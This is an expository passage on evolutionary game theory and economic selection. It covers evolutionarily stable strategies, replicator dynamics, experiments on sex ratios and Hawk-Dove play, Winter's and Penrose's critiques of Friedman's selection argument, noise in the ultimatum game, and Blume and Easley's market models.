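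Maynard Smith and Price wanted a test that would separate equilibria that resist newcomers from those that do not, without having to solve an equation of motion. Their evolutionarily stable strategy, from 1973, is a strategy that, once common, out-earns any rare mutant strategy. Write *u*(*p*, *q*) for the payoff of strategy *p* against strategy *q*, either of which may be mixed. Then *p* is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy *q*, one of the following holds:

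1. *u*(*p*, *p*) > *u*(*q*, *p*), so the mutant does worse against the incumbents than they do against each other; or
2. *u*(*p*, *p*) = *u*(*q*, *p*) and *u*(*p*, *q*) > *u*(*q*, *q*), so the mutant does equally well against the incumbents, but the incumbents do better against the mutant than it does against itself.

A rare mutant meets almost only incumbents, so its payoff against them matters first. Its payoff against other mutants matters only if it does exactly as well against incumbents as they do against each other. An evolutionarily stable strategy is always a best response to itself, so everyone playing it is a symmetric Nash equilibrium. If everyone playing the same strategy is a strict equilibrium, that strategy is always evolutionarily stable.

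In the telephone example, doing without a telephone fails the test because the newcomers tie with the incumbents and then do better among themselves. The half-and-half mixture in the trading game passes, although it is also only a weak equilibrium, so the result depends on the tie-breaker. Against a mutant that is bold with probability *q*, the half-and-half trader earns 2.5 − 2*q*, while the mutant earns 2 − 2*q*² against its own kind. The difference is 2(*q* − ½)², which is positive for every *q* other than one half. For example, the half-and-half trader earns 0.5 against mutants that are always bold, while those mutants earn nothing against each other.

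Maynard Smith and Price imagined a population where every animal carries the same mixed strategy, but the replicator equation describes one where each individual carries a pure strategy. The test is still informative if we apply it to the population state, treating each strategy's probability as the share of individuals who play it. Taylor and Jonker and later several others showed that an evolutionarily stable state is asymptotically stable under the replicator equation.

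Josef Hofbauer and colleagues proved in 1979 that a population near an evolutionarily stable state returns to it under the replicator equation. Let *p*ᵢ be the strategies' shares at the stable state and *x*ᵢ their current shares. The sum of *p*ᵢ ln *x*ᵢ over the strategies in use at the stable state is largest when every *x*ᵢ equals *p*ᵢ. Under the replicator equation, this sum changes at a rate equal to the payoff that *p* would earn in the current population minus the population's average payoff. Evolutionary stability means that this difference is positive in every other nearby state, so the sum rises until the population is back at *p*. For the trading game, the difference is 2(*x* − ½)², the same expression as before.

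The test is sufficient for stability but not necessary. The following game, a standard example, has three strategies.

| Payoff to | against 1 | against 2 | against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| strategy 2 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| strategy 3 | −1 | 3 | 0 |

With a third of the population on each strategy, all three earn 2/3, so the state is a Nash equilibrium. It is not evolutionarily stable, because mutants who always use strategy 1 earn as much against the even mixture as it earns against itself, and they earn 0 against each other while the mixture averages −4/3 against them. Yet when each individual has a fixed strategy, the replicator equation brings the shares back to a third each after any small disturbance. If strategy 1 becomes a little too common, it gains at first, but strategy 2 then shrinks and strategy 3 grows. Strategy 1 does well against strategy 2 and badly against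 strategy 3, so it soon earns less than average, and the shares spiral back toward the equilibrium.

Sandholm shows that a slightly stricter version of the test guarantees asymptotic stability under several families of dynamics beyond the replicator equation, including some in which people can adopt strategies that nobody around them uses. Among other things, this version requires every unused strategy to earn strictly less than those in use. Ross Cressman had already proved the same stability result for dynamics with payoff-monotone growth. This makes the test more useful than any single equation to someone who knows a game's payoffs but knows only roughly how success affects growth.

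### When the outcome depends on the starting point

Many games have more than one stable equilibrium. In the stag hunt, which goes back to a story by Rousseau, hunters meet in pairs. If both hunt stag, they catch one and get 5 each. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0. A hunter who hunts hare always gets 3.

If *x* is the share of stag hunters, they average 5*x*, and the replicator equation is

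d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(5*x* − 3)

Stag hunters earn more than hare hunters only when *x* is above 0.6. A population that starts with 61 per cent stag hunters ends up hunting only stag, and one that starts with 59 per cent ends up hunting only hare. Both end states are strict equilibria and evolutionarily stable. At exactly 60 per cent the two strategies earn the same, so that state is also a Nash equilibrium, but it is unstable. Hunting stag, unlike bargaining boldly, earns more the more common it is, so even the slightest disturbance grows until the population hunts only stag or only hare.

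Mailath notes that the threshold is the same under any deterministic dynamic in which the strategy with the higher payoff grows, since only the sign of 5*x* − 3 matters. If every starting share between 0 and 1 were equally likely, the population would end up hunting hare in 60 per cent of cases, with everyone earning 3 instead of 5.

Players who reason would have to guess which equilibrium the others expect, but under selection the starting shares of the strategies determine which equilibrium the population reaches. Still, if everyone in a population hunts hare, we can conclude only that hunting hare is a best response when the others do the same. A few stag hunters who arrive there will die out, even though a population of only stag hunters would be better off.

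### A test with fish

The best-known biological example of selection toward a Nash equilibrium is older than game theory. In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher explained why most animals produce about as many sons as daughters. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so if a population of 20 males and 80 females has 160 young, the males average 8 offspring each and the females 2. A parent of sons therefore has four times as many grandchildren per child as a parent of daughters. Genes that lead to more sons spread, males become more common, and the advantage of having sons shrinks until it disappears at equal numbers. The strategy is the mix of sons and daughters, and the payoff is the number of grandchildren. The equilibrium is weak, like the one in the trading game, because in a balanced population a parent does equally well with any mix.

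Selection on the sex ratio is hard to study experimentally because in many species the sexes are already balanced, which leaves little variation for selection to act on. Conover and Van Voorhees (1990), in *Evolution of a Balanced Sex Ratio by Frequency-Dependent Selection in a Fish*, used the Atlantic silverside, a small fish whose sex depends partly on water temperature and partly on genes. They kept five populations for five to six years at constant temperatures that at first produced far more of one sex than the other. Over the following generations the rarer sex became more common, until the sexes were balanced. Fish can't calculate how many grandchildren they will have, so reasoning about best responses can't explain the change.

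Basolo (2001), in *The effect of intrasexual fitness differences on genotype frequency stability*, objects that Conover and Van Voorhees took equal numbers of sons and daughters as Fisher's prediction without establishing that both took equal resources to produce. Fisher's theory predicts that parents as a whole will put equal resources into sons and daughters, so if a son took twice the resources of a daughter, the equilibrium would have two daughters for every son. The objection weakens the experiment more as a test of Fisher's exact prediction than as evidence for the mechanism, since the change favoured the rarer sex in every population.

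Basolo's work on the southern platyfish partly fills the gap. Laboratory experiments found no difference in the resources needed to produce males and females of that species, and populations that started with unequal sex ratios moved to equal numbers along paths close to those predicted by computer simulations. In the 2001 experiment, Basolo started two populations with equal numbers of males and females and a mixture of genotypes that should have stayed constant if all were equally fit. After 28 weeks the sex ratios were 0.47 and 0.49, not significantly different from one half, but females of the earliest-maturing genotype had gone from 4 to 14 per cent in both populations, presumably because they could breed sooner. Many mixtures of genotypes yield a balanced sex ratio, and selection for early breeding moved the populations from one of these to another.

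Selection of this kind can be very slow. Carvalho, Sampaio and colleagues (1998), in *An experimental demonstration of Fisher's principle*, bred fruit flies carrying a trait that makes fathers produce mostly daughters. The share of males rose from 16 to 32 per cent in 49 generations, and the researchers estimated that reaching 49 per cent would take 330 generations.

### A test with people, and why the matching matters

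So far all the traders have belonged to one population. Suppose instead that every deal takes place at somebody's stall, that owners only ever bargain with visitors, and that the two groups evolve separately. Let *x* be the share of bold owners and *y* the share of bold visitors. An owner's payoff depends only on what visitors do, and the other way round, so there are two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(1 − 2*y*)

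d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − 2*x*)

An even split between bold and cautious in both groups is still a Nash equilibrium, but it is no longer stable. Suppose 51 per cent of owners and 49 per cent of visitors are bold. A bold owner earns 1.53 and a cautious one 1.51, so boldness spreads among owners. A bold visitor earns 1.47 and a cautious one 1.49, so boldness declines among visitors. Each change reinforces the other until all owners are bold and all visitors cautious. If the visitors had started out slightly bolder than the owners, they would have ended up with the larger share of every deal. Mailath reports that Klaus Ritzberger and Weibull proved in 1995 that when each position in a game has its own population, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable under the replicator equation.

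The same payoffs should therefore lead to a mixture when everyone meets everyone, and to a complete division of roles when two groups meet only each other. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested this prediction on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with a version of the same game.

| Payoff to a player who chooses | against Hawk | against Dove |
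|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 0 | 15 |
| Dove | 3 | 9 |

The mixed equilibrium of this game is two-thirds Hawk. Seven sessions had 12 students and an eighth had 10, and each session had 20 two-minute periods. The computer gave every student a random strategy at the start of each period. Students could then switch whenever they liked, and saw their current earnings and the average choices and earnings of their opponents. In ten of the periods, each student earned the average payoff against everyone else in the room. In the other ten, the computer split the room into two groups, and each student earned the average payoff against the other group. The students knew that both arrangements existed but not which one was in force, and the screen looked the same in both. Each arrangement came first in half the sessions.

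The table compares the predictions with the estimated values at the end of a period.

| | One population: predicted | One population: observed | Two populations: predicted | Two populations: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| share of Hawk play (%) | 67 | 69 | 50 | 58 |
| gap in Hawk play between the groups (percentage points) | 21 | 23 | 100 | 60 |
| total earnings (% of the maximum) | 56 | 55 | 100 | 77 |

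(In the one-population periods the groups meant nothing, and the predicted gap of 21 points is just what chance produces when one compares the more hawkish half of a small room with the rest.)

With one population, play reached the mixed equilibrium within seconds and stayed near it, even though everyone could have earned 9 instead of 5 if all had played Dove. With two populations, the groups moved apart throughout the period but got only part of the way to the predicted outcome. They moved toward it even though it gives 15 to each member of one group and 3 to each member of the other. The same students took part in both arrangements, so differences in character or culture can't explain the contrast.

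The students' individual choices were much less orderly than the totals. In the one-population periods, only about 60 per cent of students were playing the better strategy at any moment, not much more than the 50 per cent expected from chance. This still fits the theory, because the two strategies earn almost the same near the mixed equilibrium, so students had hardly anything to gain from choosing the better one. In the two-population periods, where the difference in payoffs grew as the groups separated, the share playing the better strategy rose to about 80 per cent.

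Oprea and colleagues also used the random starts to test whether the starting point affects which group becomes the Hawks. In theory, a group that starts above two-thirds Hawk, facing a group that starts below, should become the Hawks. When the random start favoured the group that had been more hawkish in the previous period, that group took the role again in 17 of 19 cases. When it favoured the other group, the previous Hawks kept the role in only 9 of 20. The starting shares therefore had a large effect, but a smaller one than predicted, since in theory the roles should have switched in all 20 cases. The replicator equation depends only on the current shares, so it leaves out students' memory of the previous period.

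Hawk play also jumped at the start of the two-population periods, especially the later ones, before it declined. Oprea and colleagues suspect that the two groups were briefly fighting over which would give way, which is hard to explain by payoffs at that moment. The subjects could also see which strategy earned more and switch to it, and none were replaced through births or bankruptcies. The experiment therefore tests whether behaviour moves toward higher payoffs and where that leads, but not whether selection among fixed habits causes the movement.

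Earlier laboratory work had given the two-population prediction much less support. In an experiment that Daniel Friedman, one of the three researchers, published in 1996, groups played Hawk-Dove games for 10 to 16 rounds and came within one player of the predicted division of roles in only 14 per cent of cases. Oprea and colleagues think that may have been too few rounds to test a prediction about the long run.

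## What selection needs: variety, lasting habits and enough time

### Strategies that nobody has tried

The students in the Hawk-Dove experiment could use either strategy at any moment. Under selection, however, a strategy can spread only if somebody already uses it, so the all-cautious population could remain in a state that was not a Nash equilibrium until bold newcomers arrived.

A single newcomer may not be enough, though. Suppose most traders leave one successor on average, and a newcomer with a better strategy leaves an average of 1.1. Suppose also that the actual numbers follow a Poisson distribution, the simplest assumption. The newcomer's line then has about an 82 per cent chance of dying out. The replicator equation, which describes very large populations, omits this risk. With ten independent newcomers, the chance that at least one line lasts rises to 86 per cent.

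Repeated arrivals help less when an improvement takes two changes at once. Suppose stallholders earn 10 a day and could earn 12 by buying a lamp and staying open after dark. Either change alone costs 1 a day and attracts no customers, so an apprentice who makes only one earns 9, and that variant tends to die out. The population keeps earning 10 until somebody makes both changes together, or makes the second before the first has disappeared. Until then it is not at a Nash equilibrium, however many apprentices have tried one of the changes.

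We also learn more from mutants about whether a population will stay where it is than about how it got there. Huttegger and Zollman, in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory*, object to biologists' reliance on Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability for this reason. A population may be unlikely to reach a strategy even if that strategy resists every rare mutant.

A strategy may also spread without earning more if newcomers are more likely to start with it than with its rivals. If apprentices turned out cautious more often than bold whoever trained them, caution would gain ground even if profits had no effect on anyone's growth. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) used a control without selection to check for this kind of bias. Their market had twenty language-model agents that solved arithmetic problems, and rewritten copies of successful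 agents' instructions replaced those of bankrupt agents. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent when the market fined wrong answers and fell to 10 per cent when it charged for the length of the output. It also drifted from 38 to 67 per cent in the control, though this change was not significant over ten runs. Comparing the markets with the control, they could attribute both changes in accuracy to selection, as well as the shorter output when length was charged for, but not the longer output when wrong answers were fined.

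### Winter's critique of Friedman

Friedman thought it did not matter to his selection argument whether profitable behaviour came from habit or from chance. Sidney Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that the difference does matter.

Suppose each bakery in a region tosses a coin every January to choose between an efficient and a wasteful way of running its ovens. The efficient half earn more and open new shops. The next January every bakery tosses again, and half of the new shops turn out wasteful. Efficiency becomes no more common, even though efficient bakeries earn more every year.

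Winter examined the argument with simple mathematical models of an industry whose firms grow and shrink. Half a century later, in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, Winter (2016) recalled that the conclusion depended on several assumptions that Friedman did not mention. Firms' behaviour must persist, profitable firms must expand, and habits that suit current conditions must also suit later ones.

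The last of these weakens Friedman's use of the argument the most. Suppose a bakery sells 100 − 10*p* loaves at a price of *p*, and each loaf costs 6 to make. The most profitable price is 8, which gives a profit of 40. One group of bakers calculates this price, while another adds a third to cost and also arrives at 8. As long as costs stay at 6, both groups earn the same, so selection favors neither.

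Now suppose the cost of a loaf falls to 3. The calculating bakers charge 6.50 and earn 122.50, while the mark-up bakers charge 4 and earn 60. Economists mostly use the maximization hypothesis to predict such responses to change, and in an industry full of mark-up bakers its prediction would fail immediately, even though every baker had charged the profit-maximizing price for years. Selection had acted only on the prices the two rules gave at a cost of 6, which were the same. If the cost stays at 3, the mark-up rule will start to become less common, but only in later years.

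After criticizing the argument, Winter (1971) proved a theorem in *Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* on when selection among satisficing firms leads a competitive industry to the textbook outcome. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough. Firms that satisfice keep their decision rules while profits are acceptable and look for new ones when they aren't. The "innovating remnant" consists of firms that keep trying new rules while the rest are content. Without them, an industry whose firms all have unit costs of 6 would never discover the method that costs 5.

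### What lasts in a firm

Animals inherit genes, but what a firm keeps from one year to the next is less obvious. Edith Penrose's *Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm* (1952) attacked the comparison between firms and animals on this ground. She thought it obscurantist to describe a firm's growth as the unfolding of its genetic nature, and she complained that treating innovations as chance mutations "leaves them essentially unexplained", since people innovate on purpose. Levallois suggests that Penrose's attack involved social and cultural values as well as analytical ones.

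The complaint about innovation is fair in that the selection argument doesn't explain where new strategies come from, but the argument doesn't need to. A baker who invents a better oven on purpose adds as much variety as one who discovers it by accident. The complaint about heredity is more serious, because selection needs something that lasts, such as habits.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, Nelson and Winter (1982) used routines, the regular ways in which an organization does things, as the lasting habits that selection needs. Their firms have capabilities and decision rules at any given time and search for better ones. They study how an industry changes, often by computer simulation, rather than concentrating on its equilibrium.

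Some of the evidence for routines came from researchers at the Carnegie Institute of Technology who had watched firms make decisions. According to Winter, they found that large firms mostly followed standard operating procedures instead of working out their prices, output and mix of inputs afresh each time. He adds that this need not be bad management, since managers have other things to attend to. Later psychological work gave a reason why routines last. Winter cites an experiment by Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan (1994) in which pairs of people practised a task together. It indicated that people store their part in a routine as procedural memory. This kind of memory holds skills, which are harder to change than written procedures.

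So routines make the persistence premise believable, at least for work that people repeat often, but they also worsen the danger in the mark-up example. If a firm can't easily drop a routine, a good one lasts long enough for selection by profit to favor it, but the firm will keep using it after conditions no longer suit it.

Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) distinguish a firm from the habits and routines it carries, which are what get copied. A firm prospers or fails as a whole, so selection can also spread bad routines that happen to accompany good ones. Suppose a bakery with excellent bread and a poor accounting system opens ten branches, all using the same system. An observer who counted accounting systems might conclude that this one was good, when it spread because of the bread.

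### Profit and growth

Even a lasting and profitable routine spreads only if profit leads to growth. Suppose firm A earns 12 per cent a year on its capital and pays three-quarters of that to its owners, while firm B earns 8 per cent and pays out half. A grows by 3 per cent a year and B by 4. If they start equal, B will be twice the size of A after about 72 years, although A was more profitable throughout. In evolutionary game theory, B has the higher fitness, so we would predict the wrong winner if we measured payoffs in profit.

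Competition can reverse this result. Suppose expansion lowers the price and both firms' returns fall by the same number of percentage points. When returns have fallen by 4 points, to 8 per cent for A and 4 per cent for B, both firms grow by 2 per cent a year. If returns fall further, A grows faster, and it still earns 4 per cent when B earns nothing. B therefore wins only if its returns stay high enough, for instance because the whole market is growing.

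Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, extends Winter's critique by asking what rational or maximizing behaviour means in an evolutionary setting, and finds no straightforward answer. In the two-firm example, A's owners may be doing what they want, which is to live well from their firm. If firms like B take over, the industry may reach a Nash equilibrium of a game whose payoffs are growth, but this need not be an equilibrium of the game the owners think they are playing.

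### A steady supply of inferior rules

Newcomers can introduce a missing best response, but they also bring back strategies that selection had nearly removed. Suppose an industry has two pricing rules, and firms with the inferior rule grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly than the others. Each year 1 per cent of firms, chosen without regard to their rule, close for reasons such as the owner's retirement, and new firms replace them. The founders know nothing about the industry, and half of them start with the inferior rule. If *y* is the inferior rule's share, then

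d*y*/d*t* = −0.05*y*(1 − *y*) + 0.01(0.5 − *y*)

The first term is the replicator equation for two strategies whose growth rates differ by 0.05. The other term accounts for firms retiring and entering. A fraction *y* of retiring firms use the inferior rule, equal to its current share, and half of the entrants use it.

If the inferior rule's share starts at 50 per cent, entry at first has no effect and selection cuts the share by 1.25 percentage points a year. As the share falls, selection removes less each year, and more entering firms than retiring firms use the inferior rule. The two effects balance at about 9 per cent, where selection removes and entry adds 0.41 percentage points a year. The share takes about 83 years to fall to 10 per cent and never falls below 9 per cent.

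With a growth disadvantage *s*, a replacement rate *m* and entrants evenly split, the general solution is *y* = [*s* + *m* − √(*s*² + *m*²)]/(2*s*), which depends only on the ratio of *m* to *s*.

| Firms replaced each year | Final share of the inferior rule, if it costs 5 points of growth | Final share, if it costs 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 1 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent | 29 per cent |
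| 5 per cent | 29 per cent | 45 per cent |

The industry stops changing at a state that is not a Nash equilibrium, because every firm with the inferior rule would do better with the other one. In the trading game, bold and cautious traders both persist because they earn the same. Here the inferior rule persists although it always earns less, so a rule's survival alone doesn't show that it is as good as its rivals.

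The mix of rules that entrants use matters as much as the number of entrants. If only a tenth of them used the inferior rule, its share would settle below 2 per cent. If they copied incumbents at random, they would use the two rules in their existing proportions. Entry would then not change either rule's share, and selection would eventually eliminate the inferior rule.

The same equation applies when firms forget their rules. Suppose nobody enters or leaves, but each year 1 per cent of firms forget their rule and choose again by tossing a coin. The inferior rule's share again settles at 9 per cent. In the extreme case, every firm tosses a coin each year, as the bakeries did every January, and the share stays at one half.

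### When a mistake costs almost nothing

As the inferior rule's payoff disadvantage shrinks toward zero, the rule's share of the population in the entry example approaches its share among entrants. In some games the disadvantage shrinks by itself, because the population stops producing the situations in which the mistake lowers payoffs.

The standard case is the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive offer, so a proposer who expects this should offer as little as possible. Game theorists call this outcome subgame-perfect, meaning that each player's plan is a best response in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. In experiments, however, proposers most often offer half, and responders often refuse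 low offers.

In *Learning To Be Imperfect*, Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995) asked whether trial and error would get rid of such refusals. They wanted to model people who learn, but used the replicator equation, adding a small share of players who use a strategy picked up elsewhere. One version of their equation, in which novices replace players who leave, has the same form as the entry example.

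They explain the mechanism with a smaller game. A proposer can offer an even split, which gives both players 2 and which responders always accept. Or the proposer can make a low offer, which gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and nothing to either if not. Let *x* be the share of proposers who offer the even split, and *y* the share of responders who would accept a low offer. An even split earns 2 and a low offer earns 3*y* on average. Responders who accept low offers earn 1 more than those who refuse, but only when they get one, so their average advantage is 1 − *x*. Without noise,

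d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(2 − 3*y*)

d*y*/d*t* = *y*(1 − *y*)(1 − *x*)

The share of accepting responders never falls, but it stops rising when low offers disappear. If every proposer offers the even split and no more than two-thirds of responders would accept less, the population is at a Nash equilibrium. Proposers can't gain by offering less, and responders who would refuse a low offer never receive one, so they earn as much as the others and selection doesn't remove them.

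Noise has two opposite effects on this state. A few stray proposers keep making low offers, so responders who refuse them earn less than those who accept. But noise among responders pulls them toward an even mixture of accepting and refusing. Gale and colleagues call this pull drift, since payoffs don't cause it. If noise is low and affects responders less than about 5.8 times as much as proposers, the penalty for refusing outweighs drift. Acceptance then rises past two-thirds, low offers start to earn proposers more, and the population moves to low offers that nearly everyone accepts. If responders are noisier than that, the even split can last.

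For example, if stray behaviour replaces proposers at a rate of 0.001 and responders at a rate of 0.01, the equations have a stable state in which about 0.12 per cent of proposers make low offers and 47 per cent of responders would refuse them. Responders who would refuse low offers lose about a thousandth of a unit on average, and the drift is strong enough to offset this loss. A low offer would earn a proposer only 1.6 on average, compared with 2 for the even split.

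Gale and colleagues also ran the full game on a computer, with 40 units to divide and offers from 1 to 40. Each responder had a minimum acceptable offer, and at the start every offer and every minimum was equally common.

| Noise among responders, compared with proposers | Offer on which proposers settled, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| ten or a hundred times as high | 9 |
| equal | 7 |
| a tenth as high | 2 or 3 |
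| a hundredth as high | 1 |

In these runs, the outcome depended on which side was noisier and hardly at all on the total amount of noise. The researchers expect responders to be noisier, because people are less attentive when less is at stake. When they made noise depend on the stakes in this way, the offer settled at 9 in all sixteen versions they tried.

Gale and colleagues warn readers not to remember the paper for the figure of 9, since it changes with the strategies that stray players bring. The result in the smaller game also depends on the payoffs. If a successful low offer earned the proposer 5 instead of 3, it would earn more on average than the even split even when half of responders refused, so drift toward that mixture could no longer protect the even split. The model also doesn't reproduce the experiments closely, because responders get less than a quarter of the money and refusals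 almost vanish in the long run. Gale and colleagues suggest that people bring bargaining norms from everyday life, where refusing a poor offer can protect a reputation or leave time to look for a better offer.

The general mechanism is more certain than the specific numbers. It works whenever growth rates respond smoothly to differences in payoff, and *A Model of Evolutionary Drift* finds similar effects for a wide class of payoff-monotone dynamics with a different kind of noise. It fails if every responder switches to the better strategy at the slightest difference in payoff. Responders who calculated perfectly would therefore stop refusing, but selection may preserve refusal indefinitely. The result is still close to a Nash equilibrium, though one that most game theorists would have ruled out.

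### How long conditions must last

Gale and colleagues think the subgame-perfect outcome would prevail in what they call the ultralong run, when rare shocks move a population from one equilibrium to another, but they doubt that any experiment lasts long enough to show it. Their simulations also settled temporarily before moving on. When all strategies were equally common at the start, offers always went quickly to about 9 out of 40, even in cases where they later fell to 1.

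Selection among firms can be slow even without such detours. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of two strategies' shares grows at a rate equal to the difference in their payoffs. If a better rule gives firms 5 percentage points more growth a year, the rule takes 92 years to spread from 1 per cent of the industry to half, and another 92 to reach 99 per cent. With an advantage of 1 point, each stage takes about 460 years. Few industries keep the same technology and customers for that long, so selection by growth alone can bring an industry to equilibrium only if growth rates differ greatly or the better rule is already common.

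If conditions alternate, selection may favour a rule that is not the best in any of them. Suppose boom years alternate with slump years, and firms can follow one of three investment rules.

| Growth of firms that | in a boom year | in a slump year | over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| borrow to expand | 10% | −6% | 3.4% |
| hoard cash to buy up failing rivals | −6% | 10% | 3.4% |
| expand steadily | 3% | 3% | 6.1% |

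The steady firms gradually take over the industry, although in every year one of the other rules does much better. The strategy they follow is never a best response if we measure payoffs by one year's growth, but it is the best response if we measure them by growth over the whole cycle. Whether selection has led to Nash equilibrium therefore depends on the period over which we measure payoffs, and that period must be short compared with the time selection takes.

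### When inheritance breaks up the best strategy

An apprentice can copy a master's whole way of bargaining, but animals that reproduce sexually can't pass on a strategy intact. Each parent contributes one of its two copies of every gene, so the offspring's pair may differ from either parent's. Biologists who use game theory often ignore this and look only at how well each trait or behaviour (the phenotype) does. They call this the phenotypic gambit.

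The gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, shows what can go wrong. It has a normal version, A, and a sickle-cell version, S. People with one of each (AS) have some protection against malaria, those with two normal copies (AA) lack it, and those with two sickle-cell copies (SS) have severe anaemia. The University of Washington's *Evolutionary Genetics (Genome 453) Homework 3 Key* uses West African data from Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Walter Bodmer, who counted 25,374 people with AA, 5,482 with AS and 67 with SS.

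S makes up 9.1 per cent of the gene copies in this sample. If children received their two copies at random, we would expect about 25,562 people with AA, 5,106 with AS and 255 with SS. If differences in survival explain the gap between the expected and observed numbers, people with AA were 92 per cent as likely to survive as those with AS, and people with SS were 24 per cent as likely.

AS people survive best, yet fewer than one person in five is AS. Selection can't make the type universal, because two AS parents have on average one AA child and one SS child for every two AS children. By these estimates, a population of only AS people would survive about 7 per cent better than the actual one, but the next generation would again include AA and SS people. Similarly, if only animals with two different copies of some gene played the best response in a game, breeding would keep producing animals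 that didn't, and the population could settle in a state that is not a Nash equilibrium.

Peter Hammerstein, a theoretical biologist, replied in 1996 that such a state need not be permanent, because new mutations can remove the genetic obstacle. Suppose a rare mutation places A and S side by side on one chromosome, so that parents pass them on together. If people with this chromosome had the same protection as AS people, they could pass it on to all their children, and the mutation would spread. Hammerstein called this the streetcar theory of evolution, because a population, like a streetcar, can stop many times before the terminus, and a new mutation, like a new passenger, may set it moving again. He showed that a state stable against all the mutations we can expect in the long run looks, at the level of phenotypes, like a fitness maximum, a Nash equilibrium or an evolutionarily stable strategy.

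The proof requires a wide enough range of mutations, and a useful gene can fail to spread. Imagine a third version, C, that makes people with two copies healthier than anyone else. People with one copy survive at only 92 per cent of the AS rate if their other version is A, and 70 per cent if it is S. While C is rare, almost nobody has two copies. Its carriers average 90 per cent, below the population average of 93 per cent, so C dies out before people with two copies become common enough to help it spread. Rubin (2016), in *The phenotypic gambit*, argues more generally that how genes map onto phenotypes can change the course of evolution, even in the long term, in ways the phenotypes alone don't predict. Hammerstein's reply shows that genetics need not keep a population away from equilibrium for ever, but the result depends on the right mutation occurring and on the game staying the same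 until it does.

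## Whether markets select the firms and traders that maximize profit

Friedman's argument allows economists to leave selection out of their models and assume that every firm maximizes profit. The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to this in 1957. He wrote that if survival is our basis for believing in profit maximization, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization which it implies". Economists would then model which firms gain capital and which lose it, and check whether profit maximization follows.

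Blume and Easley (2002) built such a model in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*. They separate the claim that firms which don't maximize profit disappear from the claim that the market then behaves like the textbook equilibrium of an industry of profit maximizers. Friedman's argument treats these as one claim, but the second can be false even where the first is true.

### Firms that grow from their own earnings

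In the basic model, each firm has one owner and no outside money. Production takes a period, so a firm has to buy its inputs with what the owner kept from the last period's sales. Each firm has a fixed rule for turning money into inputs and outputs. A firm that earns a higher return on its money can buy more inputs the next period.

The first claim mostly holds here. If two owners are equally patient and one firm's return is consistently higher, the other firm's share of capital shrinks to zero. Patience matters because, as in the earlier two-firm example, a less profitable firm can outgrow a more profitable one by reinvesting more. A firm that is the only maker of something people want is an exception. It can't vanish, however badly its owner runs it, because the price of its product would rise without limit as output shrank.

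An example from Blume and Easley shows how the second claim fails. Two firms use the same input to make two goods, which are unnamed in the original and called bread and butter here. From each unit of input, the bread firm makes 1 unit of bread and 0.1 of butter, and the butter firm makes 1 unit of butter and hardly any bread. Both firms maximize profit, so there are no inferior rules for selection to remove. In equilibrium they earn the same return, which requires the bread firm to have a little over half of the capital.

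Whether capital settles there depends on how readily people substitute one good for the other. If a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of bread cuts the ratio of bread to butter that people buy by more than about 0.4 per cent, the shares converge to equilibrium. If the ratio falls by less, the equilibrium is unstable. If it falls by a third of a per cent, the bread firm's share of capital ends up alternating between about 79 and 36 per cent. At 79 per cent, bread is so plentiful that it sells for a twentieth of the price of butter, and the bread firm loses more than half of its capital. In the next period bread is scarce and costs nearly seven times as much as butter, so the firm more than doubles its capital. With still weaker substitution, the cycles become longer, and eventually the shares move chaotically and never repeat.

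In each period of the cycle, an owner would gain by moving money to the other firm, but the model has no market for doing so. The industry therefore never reaches an equilibrium of the game in which owners choose where to invest, even though every firm earns as much profit as it can with the capital it has. The outcome is also inefficient, because people get too much bread in some periods and too much butter in others.

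A second example, with four firms, is more damaging to Friedman.

| Output from one unit of input | bread | butter |
|---|---|---|
| firm 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| firm 2 | 0.05 | 1 |
| firm 3 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| firm 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Firms 3 and 4 are wasteful. If a unit of input were split between firms 1 and 2, with 26 per cent going to firm 1, together they would make 0.3 units of bread and 0.76 of butter. Firm 4 makes only 0.3 and 0.7 from the same input. Yet only firms 3 and 4 survive when people hardly substitute (a response below about 0.12 per cent).

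The wasteful firms win because each makes a more even mix of the two goods, which protects it when prices swing. When bread is almost worthless, firm 3 earns about 50 per cent more than firm 1, because it has 0.15 units of butter to sell instead of 0.1, but it earns 10 per cent less when butter is almost worthless. After one period of each kind, the ratio of firm 3's capital to firm 1's has risen by a factor of 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35. In simulations of a similar market that contained only firms 3 and 4, a newcomer with firm 1's method lost everything, even if it started with a third of all capital. If firms 1 and 2 merged, the new firm could divide its money properly between their two methods and would then drive out the others.

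These examples depend on customers who barely respond to prices and firms that can't borrow, so we shouldn't read them as descriptions of typical industries. But Friedman meant his argument to apply under a wide range of circumstances, and in these examples selection alone fails to move capital to where it earns the most.

### When investors can choose

Friedman might reply that badly run firms can't find investors. Blume and Easley therefore add a market for capital. If every investor correctly foresees returns, no badly run firm ever gets any money, and the economy is in competitive equilibrium from the first day. This outcome fits Friedman's conclusion, but it results from the investors' foresight rather than from selection.

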